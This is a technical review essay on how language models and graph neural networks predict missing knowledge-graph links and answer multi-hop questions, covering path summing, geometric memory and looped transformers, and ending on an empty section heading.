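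They wrote the triples of FB15K-237 in three ways: as sentences by GPT-4, as sentences from templates, and as random numbers. In the numerical version, the fact that the film *American History X* belongs to Netflix's drama genre becomes (1254, 22, 765). Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the right token. Larger models always had a lower loss on the training triples. On the unseen triples, the loss fell with model size to a minimum and then rose again, especially after long training. This U shape was clearest in the numerical version, and the trends were noisier with sentences.

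The rise comes from overfitting, in which a model fits its training data at the expense of new cases. Large models can still match the best result if training stops at the right moment, so they are not necessarily worse at inferring edges. Wang, Tan and colleagues therefore define the optimal model size as the smallest that can reach the best test loss, within a small tolerance, at some point in training. They prove that the estimate of this size stabilizes as training gets longer, provided all smaller models fall short by a clear margin.

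The U shape also depends on the task. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to predict the next node on random walks. Their performance improved predictably with more parameters and data, following the usual neural scaling laws. This task doesn't require a model to infer an edge that the experimenter has hidden.

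For finer control, Wang, Tan and colleagues generated artificial graphs from random rules of two to four steps. A typical graph had 100,000 triples, 10,000 entities, 100 relations and 50 rules. They call a triple "atomic" if it cannot be deduced. When the ratio of deducible to atomic triples was low, raising it improved the models' test results and increased the optimal model size. Beyond a certain point, adding more deducible triples made little difference.

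The summing view would predict this. Deducible triples in the training data serve as worked examples for setting the weights in the path formula, and after enough of them, more add little. But a network that learned the rule in some other way would presumably need examples too.

Graphs with more relations led to better results, perhaps because they had fewer accidental regularities that the model could learn as rules. Graphs with more entities usually led to worse results when there were few rules and relations. Both changes increased the optimal size. The number of rules affected accuracy but had little effect on the optimal size.

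### Graph search entropy

Wang, Tan and colleagues suggest that it depends on how hard the graph is to search. Their measure, graph search entropy, is the number of entities times the uncertainty in each step of a random walk:

H(G) = Nₑ ( log λ + Hʳ(G) ).

Nₑ is the number of entities. The term log λ is the highest uncertainty about the next entity that any random walk on the graph can have. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each connected pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. λ is larger in graphs with more branches. In a ring, where each node has two neighbours, λ is 2, so log λ (in base 2) is one bit per step, the same as a coin toss. To reach the maximum uncertainty, a walk has to favour steps that leave many ways to continue, whereas each step of the walks in the 2024 paper was equally likely to go to any neighbour.

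The second term measures uncertainty about which relation the next step will use:

Hʳ(G) = −Σᵢ ρᵢ Σⱼ Sʳᵢⱼ log Sʳᵢⱼ

Here ρᵢ is the fraction of time the walk spends at entity i, and Sʳᵢⱼ is the probability that it leaves entity i by relation j. This term is zero if the graph has only one relation. The example co-authorship graph, without the supervision and employment relations, has λ ≈ 2.14, or 1.09 bits per step. With five researchers, its graph search entropy is about 5.5 bits.

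Wang, Tan and colleagues found the optimal model size for many artificial graphs, using 10,000 training steps, and plotted it against graph search entropy. A straight line accounted for 85 percent of the variation in optimal size (R² = 0.85). For each additional bit of entropy, the optimal size increased by about 124 parameters, which is 0.008 bits per parameter. The optimal size for FB15K-237, which was not part of the fit, was very close to the line's prediction.

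In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which is 250 times the figure for graph search entropy. The two numbers measure different kinds of information, so the ratio doesn't show that inferring a fact takes 250 times as much capacity as remembering one. Allen-Zhu and Li counted the bits in the process that generated the facts, while graph search entropy measures the uncertainty of a random walk on the finished graph. Wang, Tan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to this difference and partly to inference being harder than remembering, but they don't say how much each contributes.

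They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the optimal size must grow in proportion to graph search entropy. To show that a network of this size is sufficient, they construct one that never follows a path, which is surprising given the summing view. It stores a short list of coefficients for each head entity, retrieves the list when that entity appears, and converts it into probabilities for the tails. Training may well produce a different network, but the construction means that the scaling law could also hold for a network that looks up stored answers.

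### Same predictions, different computations

The comparison of distributions has a similar limitation. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions is never larger than the divergence between the two sets of probabilities given to the rules. They take this to mean that the predictions reflect how the language model weights the rules. However, the inequality only guarantees that matching rule weights lead to matching predictions, which very different weights can also produce. In the example table, "supervisor, supervisor" and "co-author, supervisor" both lead only to Chen, so two models that each relied on one of these rules alone would give the same answer with the same confidence. The proof also assumes that the model's output is a weighted mixture over rules, which is the claim in dispute.

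If the weights can vary with the head entity as well as the relation, as proposed for UMLS, the formula can fit many more patterns of prediction, including predictions the model makes in some other way. A good fit is then weaker evidence that the model sums over paths. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues themselves call their account "one (of many) valid ways" to explain how language models may come to reason.

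A more informative test would change the paths and check whether the model's predictions change as the formula predicts. For example, researchers could retrain the model without the triple (Ben, has supervisor, Chen) and measure how much the probability of Chen drops. The 2024 experiments vary the length of the training walks but do not remove particular paths.

There is also evidence that next-token training does not reliably teach models to join paths. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) discusses GPT models that learn from written-out routes through a graph and must then produce a route between a new pair of nodes. In earlier results cited in the paper, such models were right more than 90 percent of the time if the training data had shown a route to the target from the starting node or one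 of its neighbours, but only about 60 percent of the time if the nearest node with such a route was two steps away. The models had learned which nodes they had seen leading to a target, but not what followed from combining those routes. Training them to predict several tokens ahead helped, but introduced some false edges.

These graphs had no named relations, so the models had no rules to weight, and the task was to write out a valid route rather than predict a missing tail entity. The result is still evidence against a broad version of the summing view, in which next-token prediction on paths is enough to make a model combine whatever paths exist.

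The random numbers and made-up tokens carry less information than names do in real text. Wang, Tan and colleagues expect models to need fewer parameters, or at least no more, when names are meaningful. They warn that their results do not apply directly to pretraining on large bodies of text.

A pretrained model may also rely on wording more than on paths. In *Structure-Internalized Rule Language Model for Faithful Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues argue that large language models often choose evidence because it sounds plausible. In their example, a model has to infer where a film was released. It uses the rule that films from the same company come out in the same regions, although the graph supports a different rule, based on the film's language and where people speak it. They add that language models often ignore useful paths when the relations have anonymous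 labels.

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues tried to extend their idea to ordinary language. They took written solutions to maths problems and other reasoning questions, grouped similar steps into 100 clusters, and used the clusters as the nodes of a graph. Random walks on this graph joined parts of different solutions. The researchers trained four pretrained models on these walks and then on the original solutions. Each model's average accuracy on five datasets was 2.0 to 2.9 points higher than when it was trained for the same number of training steps on the original solutions alone. So random walks are useful training material even for models already trained on English. But the gain could have several causes, and the experiment did not compare the models' predictions with a sum over paths.

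### Comparisons with graph neural networks

Neither paper runs a GNN on its own test triples. The 2024 paper mentions NBFNet and RGCN only as related work, and the later paper compares language models only with one another. Its scores on FB15K-237 also can't be compared with NBFNet's, because choosing among ten options is much easier than ranking 14,505 entities.

The closest comparison comes from two other papers that use CoDEx-M, a graph with 17,050 entities taken from Wikidata. In *Leveraging Graph Structure in Seq2Seq Models for Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*, Luu, Thapa and colleagues (2026) trained small versions of T5, Google's text-to-text language model design, from scratch on triples written with English names. KGT5 receives only the question. KGT5-context also receives the head entity's neighbouring triples as text, and GA-S2S, their own design, passes the neighbourhood through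 a GNN inside the language model. The second paper, by Zhuo and colleagues, provides the NBFNet result.

| Model | Graph information available at prediction | MRR on CoDEx-M |
|---|---|---|
| KGT5 | none beyond its weights | 0.276 |
| KGT5-context | neighbouring triples as text | 0.271 |
| GA-S2S | two-hop neighbourhood through a GNN | 0.289 |
| NBFNet | the observed graph | 0.343 |

NBFNet scores well above the language models trained on the same kind of data. The two papers may not rank the candidates in the same way, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from summing over paths. Luu and colleagues quote 0.337 for ComplEx, an older method that learns a vector for each entity and relation and follows no paths when predicting.

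The GA-S2S experiments compare language models with and without a GNN on identical splits. Adding the GNN raised MRR from 0.276 to 0.289 on the medium CoDEx graph and from 0.267 to 0.297 on the large one. On the smallest graph, plain KGT5 did best, with 0.344 against 0.331 for GA-S2S. If a language model already summed over all the relevant paths in its weights, a GNN should add little. The gains on the larger graphs suggest that KGT5 misses some useful structure there, although GA-S2S also does much more computation for each question.

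Language models can do better than NBFNet when they are given more information. Zhuo and colleagues report an MRR of 0.383 on CoDEx-M for their system SIRLM, which starts from a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. The language model writes a rule, one relation at a time, and a network based on NBFNet uses it to score the candidates. *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* (2025) reports that language models tuned for the task predict links better than GNNs on graphs whose nodes come with text. The tuned models did better with two-hop neighbourhoods in the prompt than with one-hop neighbourhoods. These systems are given part of the graph, so their success doesn't show that a language model can sum over paths it has to recall.

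Some graph researchers now build link predictors that work directly on random walks. *Flock* (2025) does this for knowledge graphs with unfamiliar entities and relations, and it scores higher than the established graph models ULTRA and TRIX on all 16 such datasets in one of its comparisons. WANDER, introduced in *To Learn is to Wander* (Tichelman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also handles graphs with only one kind of edge. It samples walks from the graph, processes each one as a sequence, and combines the results into a score for each candidate. WANDER can reach further into the graph by taking more or longer walks, without retraining, whereas a message-passing network would need more layers. Like the 2024 language models, it learns from walks as sequences, but it draws new walks for every question, while those models could use only what they had learned in training.

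## The view that language models place linked entities close together

Summing over paths requires computation for each question. Noroozizadeh and colleagues propose that a language model can do much of this computation in advance, while it memorises individual facts, by placing closely connected entities near each other in its internal vector space.

In artificial graphs with tens of thousands of nodes, models trained this way found routes they had never seen. But other transformers have memorised smaller graphs almost perfectly without placing linked nodes close together.

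### A lookup table and a map

Suppose a model reads the name of entity u and scores each entity v as the next token. In the usual account of how networks store facts, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues call associative memory, the score is

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v).

Φ(u) and Φ(v) are the vectors of the two entities, and the matrix W contains the facts. The vectors are arbitrary, and any two are nearly perpendicular. In the simplest case, Ana's vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), Ben's is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and so on. W is then the adjacency matrix of the co-author graph, so the score is 1 for Ana and Ben and 0 for Ana and Chen. This is a lookup table that returns exactly the facts put into it.

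In geometric memory, there is no separate table:

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v).

A pair now gets a high score only if the two vectors point in similar directions. Training on Ana's papers pulls her vector towards Ben's and Dara's, and training on Chen's papers pulls his towards the same two. Ana's and Chen's vectors therefore become similar, although no training fact mentions the two people together. In their plain-language summary, Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare the first kind of memory to a two-column list of neighbouring countries and the second to an atlas. A reader has to follow the list row by row to get from one country to a distant one, while the atlas shows roughly where both are.

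The geometric score is the same dot product that a plain GNN uses to score a pair of nodes. A GNN computes its vectors from the graph's edges, whereas the vectors here are stored in the model.

### Why a compressed graph makes predictions

The example graph shows how a record of known edges can produce scores for missing ones. Its adjacency matrix A is a sum of simpler tables, one for each eigenvector:

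A = Σ λᵢ vᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each eigenvector vᵢ contains one number per researcher, and its eigenvalue λᵢ determines how much it contributes. The largest eigenvalue is 2.14, and its eigenvector gives Ana and Chen 0.46 each, Ben 0.44, Dara 0.56 and Eli 0.26. If we keep only this eigenvector, a pair's score is 2.14 times the product of the two researchers' numbers.

| Pair | Wrote together? | Top eigenvector only | All eigenvectors |
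|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Dara | yes | 0.55 | 1 |
| Ana–Ben | yes | 0.43 | 1 |
| Dara–Eli | yes | 0.31 | 1 |
| Ben–Dara | no | 0.52 | 0 |
| Ana–Chen | no | 0.46 | 0 |
| Ana–Eli | no | 0.26 | 0 |

Five numbers are too few to reproduce every entry in the matrix, so the approximation gives unlinked pairs nonzero scores. It ranks the three unlinked pairs in the table in the same order as Adamic-Adar: Ben and Dara, then Ana and Chen, then Ana and Eli. If we keep all the eigenvectors, every linked pair scores 1 and every other pair scores 0, so the scores no longer predict new links.

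The same compression also causes errors, such as scoring Ana and Chen higher than Ana and Ben, who did write together. With only one eigenvector, the scores depend mostly on how well connected each researcher is. A larger graph needs several eigenvectors before its regions separate.

Eigenvectors are also connected to path sums. The number of k-step walks between two nodes is an entry in the matrix Aᵏ, which has the same eigenvectors as A but with each eigenvalue raised to the power k. The two positive eigenvalues of the example graph are 2.14 and 0.66. The ratio between them is about three, but it rises to over a hundred for four-step walks. The top eigenvectors therefore preserve much of the information about long walks, and a model that stored them would have a rough summary of many paths without following any of them.

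### Node2Vec

Node2Vec, a 2016 method, works in a similar way. It learns a vector for each node from random walks, and researchers use the vectors to predict links. Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a reduced version that trains only on single edges and scores pairs by Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v). Each training step changes the vectors by

ΔV = η C V, where C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ.

Each row of V is a node's vector, and η sets the size of the step. D⁻¹A averages over a node's neighbours, and P contains the model's current probability for each pair. A step moves Ana's vector towards Ben's and Dara's, and away from the vectors of nodes that the model predicts too strongly. The same step moves Ben's and Dara's vectors towards Chen's, so Chen also affects Ana's vector at the next step. The arithmetic resembles message passing, except that it happens during training.

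On small graphs, the vectors converged to a few top eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix closely related to the adjacency matrix, even though each vector had 100 entries, far more than the graph had nodes. For a cycle, the model used only two dimensions, enough to draw a circle. Transformers produced similar but less tidy maps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix the map with a lookup table, which their version of Node2Vec can't store because it has no middle layer.

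### Finding routes in a memorised graph

The main experiment uses a path-star graph, a central node with many separate paths of equal length leading away from it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on one such graph at a time. Some training sequences were pairs of neighbouring nodes, which covered every edge in both directions. In the others, the model received a leaf, the last node of a path, and had to write the full route to it from the centre. Given leaf 20, for example, it had to write 4, 77, 88, 61, 14, 20, where 4 is the centre. The training routes covered 75 percent of the paths. The test used the leaves of the remaining paths, which shared only the centre with the training routes.

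The first node after the centre is the hardest to predict, because the model has to choose among thousands of paths. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model to predict only this node.

| Paths | Nodes per path, including the centre | Whole route correct | First node correct, trained alone | Random choice of path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
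| 10,000 | 10 | 40% | 57% | 0.01% |

With a lookup table, the model would have to work back from 20 to 14, 61, 88 and 77 before writing its first choice. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that this should be very hard to learn from the final answer alone, because a procedure with one wrong step does no better than a random one, and the number of possible procedures grows exponentially with the path's length. A model with a map only has to pick the neighbour of the centre that is closest to the leaf.

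The vectors support this explanation. On unseen paths, a leaf was usually closer to the first node of its own path than to those of other paths. The pattern was weaker but still visible in a transformer trained only on edges, so training on routes can't have been the only cause. When the researchers trained such an edge-only model to find routes, it reached high accuracy on unseen paths but soon lost that accuracy. A model with fixed, arbitrary entity vectors had not learned the task after 50,000 passes through the data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues treat this result as preliminary evidence that lookup tables are a poor basis for such chains.

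The results do not depend on attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also solved the task. Transformers did better than chance on trees that branch at every node, but did much worse when the test trees did not overlap with the training routes. On the large path-star graphs, they also needed to memorise every edge in both directions, which is related to a more general weakness with reversed facts.

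### The same task with the graph in the input

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task so that models trained on next-token prediction would fail it. Each prompt in their version contains the edges of a new graph in random order, along with its centre and one leaf. The nodes are numbered differently in each prompt. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2, 10 and 20 paths of five nodes, the transformers found the right route 50, 10 and 5 percent of the time, the rates expected from random guessing.

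Next-token training makes most of the route easy to predict. At each position, the model is given the correct route so far, so it can find the next node by looking up the previous one in the list of edges. Once it has learned to do this, the later nodes no longer help it learn how to choose the first. The same models could easily write the route backwards, from the leaf to the centre, because each node then has only one possible successor.

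Geometric memory would explain why the much larger memorised graphs were easier than graphs given in the input. A node can acquire a lasting position only if it keeps its number throughout training, and in the graphs given in the input the numbers change with each prompt. But the comparison involves small models trained from scratch, and the result depends on the training method, since models trained to predict the whole route at once did learn the task with the graph in the input.

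### No clear reason for the map

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found in tests that compression doesn't explain why their small networks built maps. The networks had enough room for a lookup table, since they memorised every edge in the middle layer when the entity vectors were fixed. Learning this table took two training steps, whereas learning a map took 100 or more. A map isn't always more compact either, because a lookup table grows with the number of edges and a map with the number of nodes, and a cycle has as many edges as nodes. The networks also built maps without being trained on routes, which is why the paper's title says that the cause is unclear.

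Training settings affect how a network stores links between entities. On a 15-node cycle, a simple network without attention built a map if its entity vectors started out small. With larger starting values and a low learning rate, it stored a pure lookup table. Raising the learning rate or adding a penalty on large weights made the storage more geometric.

### Perfect memorisation without a map

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, reported that transformers memorised many graphs without forming a recognisable map of them. They trained eight-layer transformers with about 1.6 million parameters on graphs of 60 nodes to read one node and name a node that follows it. In all cases, at least 99.9 percent of the model's top choices were correct.

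They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the distance between two nodes' vectors with the number of steps between them in the graph. The correlation is 1 if nodes farther apart in the graph are always farther apart in the vector space, and about 0 if the two distances are unrelated. The graphs included a chain, a cycle, and a 3-regular graph, in which each node has three neighbours. The small-world graph was a ring in which each node is linked to its four nearest nodes, with a fifth of the links moved to random places.

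| Rank correlation | Main experiment | All edges in both directions | Trained on eight-node walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Cycle | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3-regular | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Small-world | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

In the main experiment, only the small-world graph had edges in both directions. Training on random walks, the method used in the path-summing experiments with GPT-2, did not produce a map of the chain or the cycle.

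Reddy and colleagues explain the differences by how interchangeable the nodes are. If the model can swap nodes without affecting its predictions, it doesn't have to arrange them by distance. But symmetry alone can't explain the differences, because a ring with no moved links has 120 symmetries and still reached 0.56, while the one-way chain has only the trivial one and scored 0.04.

Overlapping neighbourhoods, which Reddy and colleagues also point to, fit the results better. In the ring, adjacent nodes share two of their four neighbours, so the model has to make similar predictions for them and can use similar vectors. In a one-way chain, no two nodes have the same successor. If this is right, a map forms most easily in graphs where counting shared neighbours predicts links well.

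For the 3-regular graph, the correlation also depended on the model's width, falling from 0.62 with vectors of 32 numbers to 0.28 with vectors of 256. So limited space seems to encourage a map in some graphs, even if it isn't necessary in others. The correlations for the chain and the cycle stayed close to zero at every width.

### Whether the two sets of results conflict

The test accounts for part of the difference. In a one-way cycle of 60 nodes, getting from node 1 to node 2 takes one step and getting back takes 59, but there is only one distance between their vectors, so even vectors arranged in a perfect circle could not match these step counts. Using edges in both directions removes this problem, but the correlation for the cycle rises only to 0.15.

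A distance test can also miss structure that Noroozizadeh and colleagues count as geometric. They found that some models arrange a graph in a zigzag, with neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. This happens when the model also uses eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. The lowest eigenvalue of the example graph is −2.14, and its eigenvector matches the top one except that the entries for Ben and Dara are negative. If we keep both eigenvectors, Ana and Chen, who have the same co-authors, have identical positions at (0.46, 0.46), while Ben, who is linked to both, is far away at (0.44, −0.44). Because the lowest eigenvalue is negative, the score of Ana and Ben still rises to 0.86, and that of Ana and Chen drops to zero. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could miss some kinds of organisation. It is unclear whether a zigzag would help a model find routes.

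Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a 15-node cycle and found that similarity between nodes fell gradually towards the opposite side, as it would on a circle. Reddy and colleagues found no such pattern in cycles of 16 and 60 nodes, so graph size is unlikely to explain the difference. Their networks were deeper, and they used different training settings, which can determine whether a model learns a map of the graph or a table of its links.

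The results are consistent with the claim that models often build maps, but not with the stronger claim that memorising a graph is enough to produce one. Reddy and colleagues did not ask their models to find routes, so their experiments don't show whether a correlation of 0.63 would help a model reason, or whether a model with a correlation near zero would fail.

### Named relations and ordinary text

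These graphs have only one kind of edge, and closeness alone can't answer a question about a particular relation. Ben's vector might be near those of Chen, Ana and Delft, but that wouldn't show which of them is his supervisor. Closeness could also make a false fact look likely. If Ana and Chen have never written a paper together, a high score for the pair is useful for predicting that they will, but it would be wrong to read it as a record that they already have.

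*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of geometric memory that does distinguish relations. An entity's vector is roughly a sum of parts, one for each fact about it. Ben's would contain one part for his supervisor and another for his employer. A small network uses the relation in the question to select the matching part. The paper proves that the vectors need to grow only with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of entities, although chaining several relations without writing out the intermediate steps can require far more space.

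In their experiments on artificial facts, transformers developed this structure during training. The researchers then froze the selecting network and gave the entities new vectors for a different set of facts. The network still selected the right answers, so it had learned a general way to read vectors, and the vectors held the facts. This mechanism recalls stored facts without directly using the closeness of two entities.

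There is little evidence yet for this view from ordinary text. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used only symbols, each with its own token, and warn that extending their findings to language is far from straightforward. A person's name may take several tokens, and a text can state the same fact in many ways. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the vector for a multi-token name may form in the middle layers, but their experiments on pretrained models are preliminary.

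Language models have long been known to place related words close together, but they can do so without combining separate links between entities. Ana and Chen, who are each linked to Ben, might have similar vectors in a pretrained model because the same web pages mention both of them or because they work on the same subject.

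## The view that chained answers are successive lookups

A program that holds the graph can look up where Ben's supervisor works, so it has no missing edge to predict. Other evidence doesn't change the answer. If all of Ben's co-authors worked in Oslo, a link predictor might reasonably raise its score for Oslo, but the lookup would still return Delft.

The strongest case against comparing multi-hop reasoning with link prediction is that a language model answers a chained question by recalling one fact and using the result to recall the next. If so, its errors should depend on how it stores facts rather than on weak or misleading evidence in the graph. In experiments that support this view, small transformers could recall both facts perfectly and still fail to join them, depending on how the second fact appeared in their training data.

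### The two-hop circuit

Much of this research builds on a 2024 experiment by Wang, Yue and colleagues. They generated a random graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 facts about each entity. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and on many of the two-hop questions that follow from them. Each question consisted of three tokens (an entity and two relations), and the model had to produce the answer as the next token.

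The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to that point it had answered at most 9.2 percent of new two-hop questions correctly. Its accuracy on these questions approached 100 percent only after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. How quickly the model generalised depended on the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts in the training data, and hardly at all on the total amount of data.

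Wang, Yue and colleagues used two methods to find what had changed inside the network. The logit lens converts a vector from a middle layer into the token the network would predict if it stopped there. Causal tracing replaces a middle-layer vector with one from a slightly different question and checks whether the answer changes.

For the question about Ben, their findings imply that the first five layers combine "Ben" and "has supervisor" into a vector for Chen, at the position of the first relation. The vector at the position of the second relation still represents "works in". The upper three layers then combine the two vectors to produce "Delft". A set of connected steps like this is called a circuit. When the model had only just fitted its training data, the vector for Chen was already there, but changing it had little effect on the answer. At that stage, the model had probably memorised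 each two-hop answer as a separate fact.

The circuit needs less storage than memorisation. With 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop training questions, a model that memorises everything has to store 313,600 items. The circuit needs the single facts in its lower layers and at most a second copy in its upper layers, so it stores no more than 80,000 items. Wang, Yue and colleagues argue that training gradually favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this, a stronger penalty on large weights made the model generalise sooner.

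The need for a second copy also explains why the model failed on some two-hop questions. The researchers kept 5 percent of the facts out of all two-hop training questions, so the model saw them only on their own. After two million training steps, it still couldn't answer questions that joined two of these facts. The upper layers apparently acquire a copy of a fact only if training uses it as the second step of a question. In a different task, comparing two people's ages, the model succeeded even with facts it had seen only on their own. It can look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so it needs no second copy.

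Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found a similar order in pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters. They could often read the bridge entity from the early layers and the answer from later ones. When a model answered wrongly, the bridge entity usually appeared somewhat later, perhaps too late for the remaining layers to supply the second fact. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one and resumed the computation from there. This corrected up to 66 percent of the wrong answers, a generous figure because it counts a question as corrected if any choice of layers worked.

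### Facts that the model has practised as a second step

The 2024 test had no questions that mixed the two kinds of fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues included such questions in their 2026 experiment, which used a graph of the same size and another eight-layer transformer. Of the 40,000 facts, 38,000 also appeared in two-hop training questions. I will call these practised facts.

 The other 2,000 were isolated facts, which the model saw only on their own.

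After long training, the model answered every new question correctly when both facts were practised, and more than 80 percent when only the first was isolated. When the second fact was isolated, accuracy stayed near zero, whether or not the first was practised. If (Chen, works in, Delft) were an isolated fact, the model could correctly answer where Chen works but not where Ben's supervisor works.

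*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) explains why an isolated fact can still serve as the first step. A transformer of this type processes text from left to right, so its vector at "has supervisor" depends only on "Ben" and "has supervisor", and is the same whether the question ends there or continues with "works in". Training on a single fact therefore also trains the first step of every chained question that begins with it, but it does not train the second step in the same way.

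Ye and colleagues also showed that a model must see a fact used as the second step during training before it can use it that way in new questions. They removed certain facts from the second step of all training questions but let them appear as the first step. The model then failed on new questions that needed these facts second, while its other answers were unaffected. The model also learned to use facts as a second step sooner when they appeared in that position more often in training.

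### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

The second lookup works only if the upper layers can identify Chen whichever fact led to him. Suppose Chen is also Eli's landlord. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this kind of case by patching. In a question like the one about Ben's supervisor, they replaced the layer-5 vector for Chen with the one the model produces for "Eli's landlord" and checked whether the model still answered "Delft".

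Early in training, such swaps usually failed, so the model represented the same entity differently in different contexts. Swaps from practised facts began to work at about the time the model began to answer new questions made of two practised facts. Swaps from isolated facts began to work later, when the model also began to answer questions whose first step was an isolated fact. Replacing the vector with random noise reduced accuracy, which shows that the model uses the vector.

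However, a model may be unable to use the bridge entity even when it can be read from a vector. Ye and colleagues identified the bridge entity with the logit lens in 92 percent of cases involving practised facts while the model was still only memorising, before its upper layers could use the information.

A second test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked at what the upper layers do with a single fact. They fitted a matrix W that predicts the final vector from the vector at an earlier layer ℓ:

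h_final ≈ W h_ℓ

For single facts, this worked almost perfectly from layer 5 onwards, because by then the lower layers have already retrieved "Delft" and the upper layers only convert it into an output. For two-hop questions, the fit at layer 5 was clearly worse, because the upper layers still have to retrieve the bridge entity from another position and apply the second relation to it.

The quality of a linear fit is indirect evidence, but blocking the flow of information supported the same conclusion. The model still recalled most single facts when the researchers stopped the last position from reading the entity's position in layers 6 to 8. But accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero when they stopped the last position from reading the bridge entity's position in those layers.

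Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that training on single facts teaches the upper layers to map representations to outputs but not to reason with them. This may be too strong, since the same layers do apply second relations to facts practised in two-hop questions. They seem to lack the particular fact, much as Wang, Yue and colleagues had proposed. In one repair, Zhang's team trained only the layers above the fifth on the isolated facts, replacing the entity and relation tokens with the network's internal vectors. Accuracy rose substantially on questions whose second step used an isolated fact, although the model had seen no two-hop questions about those facts.

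### Using the same layers twice

A looped transformer avoids the need for a second copy by running the same layers more than once:

h⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here f is the whole stack of layers, and h⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the vectors after k passes. The first pass finds Chen, and the second uses the same stored facts to look up "works in" for Chen. Wang, Yue and colleagues had already found that sharing layers in this way let their model use isolated facts, though it learned to do so slowly.

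Zhang, Wang and colleagues used four layers twice. They also tried the method on English sentences built from Wikidata facts.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped | Looped, Wikidata sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| isolated | practised | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| practised | isolated | near 0% | 97% | 79% |
| isolated | isolated | near 0% | 84% | 66% |

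Elsewhere in the paper, the looped model scores lower, at about 80 percent with an isolated first fact and 60 percent with two isolated facts. Deeper looped models did better, so depth may explain the difference. The Wikidata result also comes from an unusually dense part of the graph, with 7.2 two-hop training questions for each practised fact. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.5 for a well-known set of multi-hop questions, so ordinary text may offer much less practice.

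Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, varied the number of passes through a four-layer network. With one pass, the model never learned to join two isolated facts. With two passes it learned to do so after about 7,000 rounds of training, and with four after about 2,000. The model went through three stages: memorising the training questions, answering new questions about practised facts, and finally joining isolated ones.

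A model trained with eight passes on questions of up to 12 hops could also answer questions of up to 19 hops with more passes at test time. But too many passes made its answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. As the number of passes increased, the model's preference for the right answer rose to a peak and then fell, and the peak was lower for longer chains.

Looping doesn't always solve the problem. In *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a plain looped transformer correctly answered only 8.3 percent of questions that combined two isolated facts. The test was stricter, because the isolated facts formed a separate graph that was as large as the practised one and shared no entities with it. The model also had less practice, with two training questions per practised fact, which may be why it reached only 71.1 percent accuracy on new questions about the practised graph.

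The first pass had identified the bridge entity with near certainty, but the vector it produced had a cosine similarity of only about 0.27 to the entity's ordinary input vector, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. Fu and colleagues mixed this vector about half and half with the input vector of the entity it most strongly predicted. Accuracy on the isolated graph rose to nearly 100 percent without retraining. The model already had both facts and the right bridge entity, but the second pass had received the entity in an unfamiliar form.

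DiscoLoop, the design by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, adds a similar correction between passes during training, and it reached nearly perfect accuracy on both graphs. The correction partly serves the same purpose as a chain of thought, in which the model reads the name of the bridge entity as an ordinary token. They cite earlier work in which training on written intermediate steps also raised accuracy on two isolated facts to nearly 100 percent.

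### Stored facts and edges in a graph

None of these papers tests a graph neural network on the same questions, so a comparison has to be based on how the networks work. In message passing, each layer applies a learned update to the vectors that arrive along the edges. The edge from Chen to Delft is available at every layer, even if no training question used it. NBFNet can have different weights in each layer, but those weights determine how to combine relations and don't store facts such as where Chen works.

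In an ordinary transformer, each layer's weights contain both facts and the means of using them, so a fact can be present in the lower layers but missing from the upper ones. A GNN that reads its edges from the graph does not have this problem, which counts against the comparison.

Looping makes a transformer more like a GNN, since the same update can use the same facts at each step. But in a GNN, an edge leads to Chen's node whatever numbers that node's vector contains, while a looped transformer has to identify Chen from the vector itself. The DiscoLoop experiments show how this identification can fail.

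### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

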